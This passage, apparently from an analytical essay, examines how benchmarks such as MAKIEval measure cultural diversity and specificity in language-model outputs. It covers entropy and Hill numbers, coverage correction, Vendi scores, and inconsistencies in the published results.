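A model that dressed every Chinese teacher in hanfu would score well if entities were matched by origin, but it would misrepresent Chinese schools. Entity lists can also be out of date. Naous and colleagues found that most of the Korean, Chinese and Japanese first names in Wikidata had fallen out of use, so they used government statistics for Korea and China and a name generator for Japan.

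Present-day use is closer to what most people would want a model to get right. Origin is easier to measure, because it is often a single fact that a database can store, while use is a matter of degree and changes over time. The obvious way to measure use is to ask people, as Stepanyan and colleagues did when they asked annotators whether an item was part of a category "in the culture of your country". An American could reasonably say yes to pizza. But they asked Gemini for items "from" each country, which sounds more like origin, so the collection mixes the two. Researchers could reduce the confusion by recording origin and use separately, though this would require more annotation.

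### A country is a rough stand-in for a culture

A more basic objection to all these methods is that cultures do not follow borders. *Camellia* has one list of Indian dishes for speakers of Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati, although food in Kerala is very different from food in Gujarat. SCALE uses a single main language for each country, which Stepanyan and colleagues admit does not suit places like India and Nigeria. The only Arab country in MAKIEval is the United Arab Emirates, where most residents are foreign nationals, many from South Asia, so biryani might be a more typical dinner there than any dish a database lists as Emirati.

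Borders also change. Franz Kafka was born in Prague when it was part of Austria-Hungary and died a citizen of Czechoslovakia. Neither state still exists, so a program that looks for an exact match with a present-day country would not find one.

Studies use countries for a practical reason, which is that data is available at that level. Databases record countries, users mention them in prompts, and researchers can recruit annotators by country. Li and colleagues took their 110 countries and regions from the World Values Survey and noted that the same method would work for cultures within a country. Stepanyan and colleagues' one-vote rule is partly meant to allow for variation within a country, because a dish that two annotators reject may be an everyday food where the third grew up.

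Country labels are good enough for some purposes. Without any theory of Indian culture, they can be used to detect that a model has answered a request about India with forty Italian dishes. But a model that names forty Punjabi dishes and nothing from the rest of the country would get the same credit as one that covers every region. Detecting that difference would require labels for states or communities, for which there is less data. Wikidata has so few Indian dishes with Malayalam names that a test of food from Kerala that relied on it would probably leave even more of the model's answers unmatched.

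## How is diversity measured, and what does a count of distinct items miss?

MAKIEval's diversity score is the number of different entities in all the texts a model writes for one prompt. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, three English texts about an American reader mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once, so the score is 2.

A general class counts as much as a particular item. In the same example, three Chinese texts mention *In Search of Lost Time*, *Pride and Prejudice* and science fiction, which gives a score of 3. A model that sometimes writes "soup" and sometimes "miso soup" could therefore get two points for the same dish.

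### What the counts were

Scores in the study range from a handful of entities per prompt to more than a hundred. DeepSeek-V3's English texts about an American reader scored close to 1, and all but one named *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

The number of distinct items varies widely by topic. Across all models and languages, the program found 6,978 different entries for books but only 986 for transportation. An average over the six topics therefore probably depends mostly on books, food and music, where models have more room to differ.

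Zhao and colleagues give two sets of averages for the models, and the two don't agree:

| Model | Average in the main text | Average in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 36.65 | 39.26 |
| Mistral | not given | 34.25 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | not given | 27.61 |
| Aya Expanse | not given | 25.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not given | 19.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.62 | 16.53 |
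| Qwen2.5 | not given | 13.25 |

The main text and the appendix text both describe DeepSeek-V3 as the least diverse model, but the appendix table shows lower diversity for Qwen2.5. The final version, from November 2025, still contains both sets of numbers.

The appendix averages may cover only part of the data. To three decimal places, all seven equal a whole number divided by 114, the number of combinations of 19 countries and six topics. An average over all 13 languages would have 1,482 combinations and would rarely fit this pattern. An average using one language per country would fit it, but Zhao and colleagues do not describe the table that way. The overall pattern is the same in both sets of figures, with Llama 3.1 first and its figure more than twice DeepSeek-V3's, but it is uncertain which model comes last.

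Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models write more varied texts about a country when prompted in that country's own language. They expected this because web pages in Hindi, for example, probably describe Indian life in more varied and less stereotyped ways than pages in German. Prompts in the matching language produced 26.5 different entities on average, about 12% more than the 23.6 for other languages. There were many counterexamples across models, languages and topics.

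Part of this difference could come from English. It is the matching language for five of the 19 countries, so it accounts for 26% of the matching pairs of language and country but only 6% of the non-matching pairs. If English texts yield more entities whatever the country, perhaps because Wikidata has the fullest set of names in English, the matching average rises even if using a country's own language makes no difference. English prompts would have to average about 14 more entities than prompts in other languages to explain the whole gap. That seems a lot, so matching the language to the country may also have an effect, but it is probably smaller than 12%.

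### One dish and nine strays

A count of distinct items doesn't measure how often each one appears. Suppose two more invented models, F and G, each write 500 texts about dinner and name one dish per text. Model F names ten dishes 50 times each, while model G names one dish 491 times and nine others once each. Both get a diversity score of 10, but someone who read twenty of model G's texts would probably see the same dish in all of them.

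Shannon entropy takes the frequencies into account. It measures how uncertain a reader would be about which dish comes next:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is one dish's share of all mentions, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up over every dish. For model F, every p is 0.1, so H is 2.30. For model G, the common dish has a share of 0.982 and contributes 0.018, while the nine other dishes together contribute 0.112, so H is 0.13.

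Entropy is hard to interpret as an amount of variety because it is on a logarithmic scale. A model with twenty equally common dishes is twice as varied as model F in any ordinary sense, but its entropy is 3.00, only 30% higher. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), a study of AI-generated pictures of places, deals with this by following a distinction that the ecologist Lou Jost drew in 2006. A community of N equally common species should have a diversity of N, while its entropy is only the logarithm of N. Taking the exponential of the entropy turns one into the other:

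Hill-Shannon diversity = e^H

Hill-Shannon diversity is 10 for model F and about 1.14 for model G, so model G's output is about as varied as that of a model with 1.14 equally common dishes. Wright and colleagues chose this measure for factual claims because a plain count ignores frequencies and entropy does not allow proportional comparisons. With Hill-Shannon diversity, a score of 20 means twice the variety of a score of 10.

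The measure belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. A setting called the order determines how much weight rare items get. At order 0, rare items count as much as common ones, so the result is the number of distinct items. Order 1 is Hill-Shannon diversity. Order 2, also called the inverse Simpson index, is 1 divided by the sum of the items' squared shares, and rare items hardly affect it.

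| Measure | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct count (order 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Shannon entropy | 2.30 | 0.13 |
| Hill-Shannon diversity (order 1) | 10 | 1.14 |
| Inverse Simpson index (order 2) | 10 | 1.04 |

Count and entropy can diverge in the same way in real data. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) examined the grammatical constructions in news articles written by several older models. Pooling all the models' texts raised the count by adding a handful of rare constructions that only one model had used. But the common constructions that every model shared dominated the pool even more, and its entropy was 3.265, below the 3.284 of the most varied single model.

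DeepSeek-V3's American readers are a more extreme case. If the one remaining text named a different novel, the count would be 2, the same as for a model that split its 500 texts evenly between two novels. But Hill-Shannon diversity would be 1.01 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2 for the other model. MAKIEval already collects the information needed to calculate Hill-Shannon diversity, and Zhao and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could do the calculation.

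The count is still the better measure of whether rare dishes ever appear, which makes it more informative for studying whether less famous parts of a cuisine are disappearing. Suppose a model names one dish 460 times and 40 regional dishes once each. If an update removed all 40, Hill-Shannon diversity would fall from about 1.8 to 1, which looks like a small change in a model that was already repetitive. The count would fall from 41 to 1. Researchers could report both measures.

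Researchers have no standard measure of diversity. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), a case study of a French language model, cites a survey that found more than 100 measures in research on language processing, and uses entropy because its properties are well understood. That survey, *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025), separates measures of variety (how many kinds there are) from measures that also reflect balance (how evenly the items are spread) or disparity (how different the kinds are). MAKIEval's score measures only variety.

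### More text, more dishes

All these measures depend on the number and length of the texts sampled, because a rare dish is more likely to appear in a larger amount of text.

Dividing the count by the number of mentions does not remove the effect of sample size. If a model names only ten different dishes, and all of them appear in its first 100 mentions, the ratio is 10% after 100 mentions and 2% after 500, although the model has not changed. The plain count tends to favour longer samples, while the ratio tends to favour shorter ones. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses a ratio called Distinct-n, which is the number of distinct word sequences in a text divided by the total number of sequences. Because Distinct-n is also affected by length, the paper reports a corrected version as well, which divides the score by the value expected from random text of the same length.

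Collecting the same number of texts from every model, as Zhao and colleagues do, still leaves a bias, because that many texts may capture nearly everything a repetitive model would write but only a fraction of what a varied model would write.

Suppose one model chooses among 100 equally likely dishes and another among 1,000. After 500 mentions each, the first will have named about 99 different dishes and the second about 394. By this count, the second model appears about four times as varied, although it has ten times as many dishes to choose from.

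To correct for this, Wright and colleagues first estimate each sample's coverage, which is the share of the model's output that the items found so far account for. If coverage is 90%, there is a 10% chance that the next mention will be something new. Nobody knows a real model's full range of dishes, but the rare items in a sample contain a clue. If many dishes have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet. The estimator, which the ecologists Anne Chao and Lou Jost published in 2012, is

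coverage = 1 − (f₁ ÷ n) × [(n − 1)f₁ ÷ ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

where n is the number of mentions, f₁ is the number of items that appear exactly once and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. The part in square brackets is usually close to 1 in a sample of this size, so coverage is roughly 1 minus the share of mentions that are one-offs.

In a typical sample of 500 from the broader model, about 304 dishes would appear once and 76 twice. The bracketed term is then 0.999, and the estimated coverage is 39%. For the narrower model, about three dishes would appear once and eight twice, and the estimated coverage is 99%. Both estimates are right, since 394 of the broader model's 1,000 equally likely dishes and 99 of the narrower model's 100 would have appeared.

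The samples are then rarefied, which means discarding mentions at random from the better-covered samples until every sample has the same coverage. Wright and colleagues reduce the models' samples on each topic to the lowest coverage that any model reached. In the example, this reduces the narrower model's sample from 500 mentions to about 50, which would contain about 39 different dishes. Comparing 394 with 39 gives the correct ratio of ten to one.

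At 39% coverage, the researcher discards 90% of the narrower model's sample and knows little about the rarest items in either model. Collecting more texts from the more varied model would be better where money allows. But the correction is cheap, and without it a study will tend to understate the difference between varied and repetitive models. MAKIEval does not correct its counts this way, so the real gap between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 could be larger than the published one.

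It could also be smaller, because the estimator treats every one-off as genuine. Wright and colleagues checked their own method and found that the program had left about 14% of the claims they examined ungrouped when they belonged in an existing group. Each mistake counts as a new, rare claim, which raises measured diversity and lowers estimated coverage. In a study of food, a misspelt dish that the program matched to the wrong entry would have the same effect.

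### Ten pasta dishes

Neither the count nor Hill-Shannon diversity accounts for how different the items are from one another. A model that names spaghetti carbonara, lasagne and eight other pasta dishes equally often scores 10 on both, and so does a model that names ten dishes from ten cuisines equally often. Most people would call the second set more varied.

Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, use a measure that can distinguish the two. They built CUBE, a benchmark for programs that generate images from text, and used it to test four of them. The prompts for the diversity test ask for a general category, such as tourist landmarks, without naming a country. A program then matches each image to the most similar item in a large collection of dishes, landmarks and kinds of art and clothing, and assigns the image that item's country and continent.

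The similarity of each pair of images depends on whether the two show the same item, come from the same country, and come from the same continent. Each match adds a weight that the researchers choose. With equal weights, images of two different Italian dishes have a similarity of 2/3, because they share a country and a continent.

The researchers then arrange the similarities in a grid, with a row and a column for each image, and calculate the grid's eigenvalues, numbers that reflect how the images fall into groups. One large eigenvalue means that most images resemble each other, while many equal ones mean that they have little in common. The researchers rescale the eigenvalues to add up to 1, put them into the entropy formula in place of the shares, and take the exponential, as before. The result, the Vendi score, is again an effective number of different items. If only identical items count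 as similar, it equals Hill-Shannon diversity.

Ten different Italian dishes have a Vendi score of about 3.6, because the largest rescaled eigenvalue is 0.7 and the other nine are 0.033 each. Ten dishes from ten countries, two on each of five continents, score about 9.4.

These weights would also give 3.6 to a set of ten Italian dishes that ran from risotto to tiramisu, because CUBE compares places, not types of food. To show that ten pasta dishes are less varied than that set, a researcher would need a different definition of similarity, perhaps one that uses Wikidata's categories. The definition also has to suit the prompt. Geographic similarity makes sense when the prompt names no country, but it would penalise a model for naming only Italian food when the prompt asks for an Italian dinner.

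The results show how much the definition matters. Each test used eight images, and Kannen and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 repetitions. For food, the Google model Imagen 2 produced the equivalent of 7.3 different dishes out of a possible eight. Counting only countries, the figure was 4.7, and counting only continents it was 2.6. The pictures therefore hardly ever repeated a dish but came from a rather small part of the world. (A perfect eight is impossible for continents, since there are not that many.)

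The final CUBE score is harder to interpret because it combines variety with quality. Kannen and colleagues divide the Vendi score by the number of images, so that the maximum is 1, then multiply it by the images' average quality, as rated by a program trained on human preferences. They sensibly want to avoid giving a high score to eight different but unrecognisable dishes. But the average quality ratings all fell between 0.21 and 0.34, so no model could have scored above 0.34, however varied its images were. Multiplying by quality lowers Imagen 2's score for food pictures from 0.91 to 0.24. Kannen and colleagues describe the scores as far from the maximum, but much of that gap comes from the quality ratings.

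Multiplying quality by variety can also hide differences between models. For landmarks, Stable Diffusion XL had a variety score of 0.84 and Imagen 2 had 0.73, but Imagen 2's images were of slightly higher quality, so both had a combined score of 0.18. Reporting the two parts separately, as the paper also does, is more informative. If this approach is applied to texts, dividing by sample size is suitable only when all the samples are equally large, because doubling a sample without changing the mix of items halves the score.

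### Variety that comes from noise

High diversity is not always a good sign. A model that picked words at random would produce a huge range of names, and milder randomness and error can also raise the score.

Temperature is the easiest to demonstrate. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, describe raising it as a common way to make a model's output more varied. Suppose that a model is about to name a dish, that one dish has a 90% chance, and that ten others have a 1% chance each. If one token settles the choice, Hill-Shannon diversity changes with temperature as follows:

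| Temperature | Chance of the most common dish | Hill-Shannon diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 98% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 4.1 |

The model has the same knowledge of food in every row. The additional dishes at 1.5 may all be good answers, but they appear because of a setting that the researcher chose. At 0.7, the setting in most of MAKIEval's tests, such a model would show close to its smallest range of dishes.

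Translation mistakes can inflate a count of distinct items. A model that is weak in Thai might translate the name of a Chinese dish literally, and differently each time, so a program that counted names would treat each version as a new dish. Such mistakes are easy to make. The name of the Sichuan dish *yuxiang rousi* means roughly "fish-fragrant shredded pork", after a seasoning, and the dish contains no fish, but an English gloss in the MAKIEval paper calls it "shredded pork with fish".

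Matching to Wikidata removes much of this noise, but the remaining errors are harder to detect. The program can match a garbled name to the wrong entry, or a model can name a real dish that makes no sense in the story. If a weak model has a family in Bangkok eat tacos in one text and borscht in the next, both dishes have Wikidata identifiers, so each one raises the count.

Hill-Shannon diversity is less sensitive to scattered errors than the count. If model G's nine strays were all mistakes, removing them would cut its count from 10 to 1 but its Hill-Shannon diversity only from 1.14 to 1. More errors would inflate Hill-Shannon diversity further. If a model had only one real dish but 50 of its 500 mentions were mistakes, each of them different, its count would be 51 and its Hill-Shannon diversity about 2, when both should be 1.

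### Do high counts mean "richer cultural awareness"?

Zhao and colleagues take the high counts of Llama 3.1 and Mistral to suggest "richer cultural awareness", though they warn elsewhere in the paper that higher values are not always preferable. The claim about awareness needs testing, because both models are small and one would not expect them to know more about the world's cultures than the larger models in the study.

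The comparison between the two Llama models is the most useful one, since they come from the same developer and Zhao and colleagues ran them with the same sampling settings. The smaller model averaged 39.3 entities in the appendix and the larger one 27.6. If the count measured awareness, a model with 8 billion parameters would know considerably more about food, books and music than a relative with nearly nine times as many. This is hard to believe. (The two are slightly different versions, 3.1 and 3.3, so size may not be the only cause.)

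Mistral's results also suggest that part of the variety is noise. It had the second-highest count but by far the lowest overlap between the entities it named in different languages, at 0.11, while the other six models scored between 0.16 and 0.21. A model with a rich and stable knowledge of Japanese food might be expected to name some of the same dishes in Italian and in Korean. Low overlap alone could have other causes, but Mistral also tended to reply in the wrong language.

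Noise can't fully explain the high counts, though. Qwen2.5 is as small as Mistral and also tended to reply in the wrong language, yet it has the lowest average in the appendix.

Differences in memorisation, as well as in errors, may explain why larger models give less varied answers. Wright and colleagues, who did correct for frequency and coverage, also found that smaller models made more varied claims. They suggest that larger models memorise more of their training data and so concentrate on fewer continuations of a prompt. If so, the larger Llama model may know more dishes than the smaller one and still name fewer of them. Wright and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they add that diversity should be judged together with whether the claims are true and relevant.

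Kannen and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.016) between the diversity of images and how well people from eight countries thought the images matched the cultural items in the prompts. The correlation between diversity and how realistic the images looked was 0.156. Although these results are for images and for different prompts from those in MAKIEval, they are a reason not to infer cultural knowledge from variety alone.

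DeepSeek-V3 could almost certainly name dozens of novels, but it scores about 1 because the score reflects only the novel it chooses by default.

A better test would start with the items that appear only once, since they account for much of a high count. Native speakers could judge whether each item in a random sample from each Llama model is real and plausible in its story. The smaller model's higher count would reflect a wider range of culture if most of its extra items passed, but not if most were out of place, such as tacos in a story set in Bangkok.

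## How is specificity measured, and does a high score mean the model knows the culture?

A diversity score ignores where items come from, so a model could earn a high one by giving every family on earth the same mixture of pizza, ramen and tacos. Specificity takes origin into account:

specificity = entities from the country in the prompt ÷ all entities in the texts

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with nine texts about an American reader, three in each of three languages:

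| Language | Books mentioned | American entities | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | *To Kill a Mockingbird* (twice), *The Great Gatsby* | all | 1 |
| German | *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea*, *The Hobbit* | 2 of 3 | 0.66 |
| Chinese | *In Search of Lost Time*, *Pride and Prejudice*, science fiction | 0 of 3 | 0.33 |

The Chinese score is a mistake. None of the three items is American, so the formula gives 0. No result depends on this figure, but it could confuse anyone who uses the example to check their understanding of the definition.

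Zhao and colleagues also use the name for a second quantity, which this section calls the specificity gain:

specificity gain = specificity with a cultural cue − specificity with the neutral prompt

A neutral prompt names no country, so there is no target to compare its texts with. The researchers instead calculate the share of entities that come from each of the 19 countries. If 4% of the entities are Italian with a neutral prompt and 16% are Italian when the prompt names Italy, the specificity is 0.16 and the gain is 0.12.

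### What Llama 3.1 scored

The paper averages each model's results over the six topics for every pairing of language and country. With neutral prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 named more items from the language's home country than from any other in 10 of the 13 languages. Zhao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the language of a prompt is itself a cultural cue.

The shares are small, though, and the highest was 0.089, for Japan in Japanese. Across all seven models, only five home-country scores exceeded 0.1 with neutral prompts, and the highest was 0.17, for DeepSeek-V3 in Japanese.

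English was one of the three exceptions. Neutral English texts scored about 0.04 for Italy and 0.004 for the United States. Pizza and spaghetti are easy to label as Italian, while much of what Americans eat and wear may have no country in Wikidata, so the gap does not show that the model prefers Italy to America.

Adding a cue in English raised the scores by different amounts:

| Country | Neutral score | Gain from naming the country | Gain from a woman's name | Gain from a man's name |
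|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| China | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Spain | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Italy | 0.038 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Thailand | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| United States | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.003 |

Using a personal name usually had less effect than naming the country, though Thailand was the clearest exception. A typical American name had almost no effect in English, perhaps because the model already defaults to an American person.

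The gains from names vary widely by country, so the researchers must have used different names for different countries. Each language therefore probably had more than the one man's name and one woman's name that the published total of 1,716 prompts seemed to imply. The total probably counts each implicit template once, whatever name fills it.

### What goes in the denominator

Even the best score in the table means that only about a fifth of the entities in texts about Japan were Japanese. The main reason is probably that most entities are things like rice, shirts and buses, which belong to no particular country. For neutral English texts, the scores for all 19 countries add up to about 0.05, so around 95% of the entities came from none of them. In other languages the total ranges from 0.04 in Thai to 0.13 in Japanese. Some of the remaining entities must come from countries outside the study,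 such as France, but these can hardly account for nine-tenths of what people eat, wear, read and ride in these stories.

Specificity can change a lot depending on whether entities with no recorded origin are counted. Suppose a model's texts contain 100 entities, of which 60 have no recorded origin, 20 come from the country in the prompt and 20 come from elsewhere. Dividing the 20 from the prompt's country by all 100 entities gives a specificity of 0.2, while dividing by only the 40 with a known origin gives 0.5.

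The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model has 20 entities with no origin, 30 from the right country and 50 from elsewhere. It scores higher than the first model by the first method (0.3 against 0.2) but lower by the second (0.375 against 0.5).

Dividing by all items measures how much of the content is distinctive of the country. Dividing only by items with a known origin measures how often the model picks the right country when it names something distinctive, which is closer to what people mean by a cultural mistake. MAKIEval's low totals suggest that it divides by all items, in which case a score of 0.2 does not mean that the other 80% were foreign.

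*Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* uses a third denominator, the number of responses. It defines specificity as the share of responses that contain at least one item from a list of Haitian entities, so a response with one Haitian dish and four foreign ones would count in full. Its scores are not comparable with MAKIEval's, although both measures are called specificity.

Researchers must also decide whether to count an item once or every time it appears. Zhao and colleagues define the set of entities as a union across all the texts, so each entity counts once. Their illustration gives the same scores either way, but real data may not. DeepSeek-V3 named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 English texts. If the remaining text had named a British novel, specificity would be 0.5 when counting distinct books and 0.998 when counting mentions. A reader of those texts would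 find the second figure far more accurate.

This example also shows a problem in the published results. Even if books scored only 0.5 and the other five topics scored 0, DeepSeek-V3's average for the United States in English would be 0.08, but the published figure is 0.038.

The paper does not explain the difference. The researchers may have pooled the topics before dividing, or included the places and readers' names they also extracted. The program may also have missed some American items, for example because Wikidata and the prompts used different names for the country. That would make the low American scores partly an error, so they deserve more caution than the rest.

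### Does English bring out the most knowledge?

Zhao and colleagues' main conclusion about specificity is that models respond to cultural cues most strongly in English, probably because English dominates their training data. For Llama 3.1, naming the country did produce a larger gain in English than in any other language for 18 of the 19 countries. (The exception was the United States.)

Gains exaggerate this advantage, because texts in a country's own language start from a higher neutral score. Adding the neutral score back gives the actual share of entities from the country:

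| Country | In its own language | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Germany | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Japan | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| China | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| India | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Spain | 0.15 | 0.20 |

DeepSeek-V3 is a more extreme case. For Japan, its final shares were close, at 0.28 in English and 0.25 in Japanese. Its gains were much further apart, at 0.28 and 0.08, because its neutral Japanese texts had already scored 0.17. English still leads for most of the 14 countries whose home language isn't English, but its lead is much smaller in final shares than in gains.

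Part of the remaining lead could come from Wikidata, which has far fewer names in Hindi than in English. Suppose a model names the same ten everyday foods and ten Japanese dishes in both languages. If the program matches all 20 in English, specificity is 0.5. If it matches nine everyday foods but only three Japanese dishes in Hindi, specificity is 0.25.

The results for Spain suggest that something like this happened. In Hindi, all seven models scored 0 for Spain, even when the prompt named it. None of the 21,000 Hindi texts about people from Spain had a match to a Spanish dish, drink, book or song. In English, naming Spain raised the same models' scores by 0.12 to 0.26. Every model also scored 0 for Thailand in Hindi.

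A fault in the shared scoring process seems more likely than every model writing vaguely about foreigners in Hindi. The models come from six developers in four countries, and it is hard to believe that none of them ever mentioned paella. Only checking the Hindi texts could confirm the fault.

The number of entries for each country probably affects the score less than the language of their names does. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) collected 332,650 cultural entities with images from Wikidata for Germany but only 29,574 for India. Yet naming the country in English increased Llama 3.1's score more for India (0.17) than for Germany (0.13). A few dozen well-known items with good entries may be enough to raise the score.

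Matching cannot fully explain the results, because the program treats every model's texts the same way. Qwen2.5, which comes from China, gained 0.35 for Japan in Chinese and 0.23 in English. None of the other six models did better in Chinese than in English on this comparison. This supports the idea that a model responds best in the languages that dominate its training.

Evidence from a different task also counts against a general advantage for English. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested whether four models could recognise stereotypes specific to the United States, the Netherlands and China. In four of eight comparisons, models did significantly better on Dutch or Chinese stereotypes when prompted in the matching language than in English. Answers to English prompts tended to be generic, while answers to Dutch prompts used the cultural context more reliably. All four models also did better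 on American stereotypes in Dutch than in English, so matching the language to the culture does not fully explain the advantage. Recognising a stereotype is a different skill from naming a dish, but if English were generally the best language for activating cultural knowledge, the models would probably have done better with English prompts here.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for part of the gap, but their data cannot show how much. A fairly easy test would be to translate the unmatched names from the Hindi texts into English and search Wikidata again. If Spain's score rose close to its English level, most of the gap would be due to the database.

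### Granularity

Specificity is easy to confuse with granularity, which is the share of entities that are particular items and not general classes. GPT-4o-mini's label determines whether an entity gets 1, like coriander, or 0, like herbs. The score is the average:

granularity = sum of the entities' scores ÷ number of entities

In the illustration about American readers, the English and German texts name only particular books, so they score 1. The Chinese texts name two books and a genre, so they score 0.67.

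Zhao and colleagues present granularity as a measure of how well a model refers to culturally specific concepts, but the coriander example shows that it measures something else. Cooks use coriander from Mexico to Thailand, and it gets full marks. The two scores can vary independently, as these possible items in a story about a Japanese dinner show:

| Item | Granularity | Specificity for Japan |
|---|---|---|
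| okonomiyaki (a savoury pancake) | 1 | 1 |
| wagashi (traditional Japanese sweets as a class) | 0 | 1 |
| spaghetti carbonara | 1 | 0 |
| vegetables | 0 | 0 |

The granularity of a model's texts depended mostly on the language of the prompt. Within one language, it varied little with the country named, apart from a few outliers such as Mistral's Turkish texts about Germany. For most models, Chinese texts had higher granularity than English or Turkish ones.

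This result is further evidence that granularity does not measure knowledge of particular cultures, since if it did, one would expect a model to be more precise about countries it knows well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Chinese may use more precise words for cultural items, or that the models may be weaker in some languages. GPT-4o-mini could also distinguish items from classes differently in Chinese. The hand check of the extraction does not rule this out, because the paper does not report the labels' accuracy separately.

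A high score is not always desirable either. Zhao and colleagues note that precise references suit people who share a background, while more general ones may work better for other readers. For example, a writer who would use "harira" in a story for Moroccan children could reasonably use "lentil soup" in one for Norwegian children.

### What a low score says about knowledge

A model may have good knowledge of a culture and still leave it out of an answer. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When the question specified a pumpkin in Japan, it answered "green", which is correct for most Japanese pumpkins.

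A larger test of this used questions about names, cities and customs, each with one American and one local answer. For the United States, the alternative to the American answer came from another country. When the question was in Turkish but gave no other cue, the model chose the Turkish answer 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the prompt stated that the user lived in Turkey, it did so 91% of the time. The results for Bangladesh, France and Russia were similar.

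The same was true of English. The model chose the American answer 60% of the time when no country was stated and 90% when one was, so it did not treat English as a clear sign that the user was American. This fits Llama 3.1's low neutral score for the United States, although the two studies measured different things.

Questions without a stated country, which Veselovsky and colleagues call "implicit", correspond to MAKIEval's neutral prompts because language is the only cue. The gap between questions with and without a stated country was smaller in larger models. It fell from 37 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, also removed much of the gap.

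A low score on prompts that don't name a country is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know the culture. It is better evidence of what users get, because few people say where they live when they ask for a story. The score on prompts that name the country comes closer to measuring knowledge, though it still counts only what the model mentions.

### A perfect score for sushi

If every text about a Japanese dinner mentions sushi and no other food, specificity and granularity are both 1, whether the researcher counts distinct items or mentions.

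More realistic stories would score lower on specificity. Families in Tokyo also eat spaghetti and pizza, but each Italian dish in a story about them would lower the model's score. A model therefore scores highest when its characters eat only what their country is famous for. Specificity has no obvious ideal value, because we wouldn't expect real Japanese dinners to score 1.

A diversity measure can detect that a model writes only about sushi, but it can miss clichés if the model varies which ones it uses. Veselovsky and colleagues found evidence that prompts which raise specificity also encourage clichés. They gave five models 24 writing tasks, from a recipe for a local dish to an explanation of photosynthesis, and collected 30 answers to each. All five models gave more similar answers when the prompt stated the user's country. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for one of Google's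 Gemma 2 models. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.317 to 0.324, an increase within the margin of error.

They then had GPT-4o compare pairs of Gemma's answers. In English, it judged the answer with a stated country more stereotypical in 40% of comparisons and the other answer more stereotypical in under 1%. It also judged the answer with a stated country more faithful to the culture in 15% of comparisons, against 4% for the other answer.

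Both results are partly inevitable, since an explanation of photosynthesis with no cultural content cannot be stereotypical or faithful to a culture. GPT-4o is also a questionable judge of stereotypes, and the researchers recommend a study with people from the cultures concerned. Still, the results show why adding more local content does not necessarily make a response better.

Specificity may not require stereotypes. Veselovsky and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it writes. They obtained the numbers by comparing the model's internal state with and without a stated country. For Turkey, steering raised the share of local answers from 56% to 70%, while stating the country raised it to 91%. But the steered Turkish texts were more varied than those written with a stated country, and GPT-4o picked them as more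 stereotypical half as often as the others. In French, GPT-4o picked the steered texts more often.

Other researchers have tried to give clichés and less obvious items different scores. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses a model to rate each text separately for faithfulness to a culture and for the rarity of its cultural concepts. Sushi might score high on faithfulness but low on rarity, while a regional pickle could score high on both. Rarer items are not always better, however, because a common breakfast may be the most accurate choice when describing an ordinary morning.

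*Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) has a model rate how familiar something is in each country, from 0 to 1, and compares the ratings, which avoids the question of where it originated. Rice would be familiar almost everywhere, so it would not count as specific to any country. Hummus could be rated highly familiar in Lebanon, Syria and Israel without being assigned to only one of them.

This method comes closer to measuring present-day use than a database of origins does, and it also works for customs, such as using the purification basin at a shrine. But its accuracy depends on what the rating model has learned. If a Nigerian dish is missing from the model's training data, the model has no basis for rating how familiar the dish is in Nigeria.

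### "Traditional" dinners

A text can name suitable and varied items and still present them as exotic. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li and colleagues looked for two signs of this, which they call markers. One was the word "traditional" or the name of the culture. The other was an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)" for an Algerian neighbour's dinner.

In Mistral's sentences, both kinds together were least common for English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries, and more common for Eastern Europe, the Middle East and most of Asia. The use of "traditional" also varied by model. For the most affected cultures, the word appeared in up to 30% of Llama 2's sentences and a far larger share of GPT-4's.

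When the prompt gave no nationality, markers were rare. GPT-4 used "traditional" or a culture's name in none of 100 sentences about clothing and 10 of 100 about food. But a prompt that mentions an Algerian makes the word "Algerian" more likely, which weakens this comparison. The differences between regions are better evidence because those prompts all named a nationality. If naming a nationality were the only cause, Swedish neighbours should have received as many markers as Algerian ones.

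The brackets may be there to help readers, since the sentences were in English and many English speakers know what a hamburger is but not what harira is. The word "traditional" is harder to defend, because it adds no information about the food and suggests that people in some countries live in the past. Li and colleagues tested only English, so it is unknown whether models explain harira to readers of Arabic.

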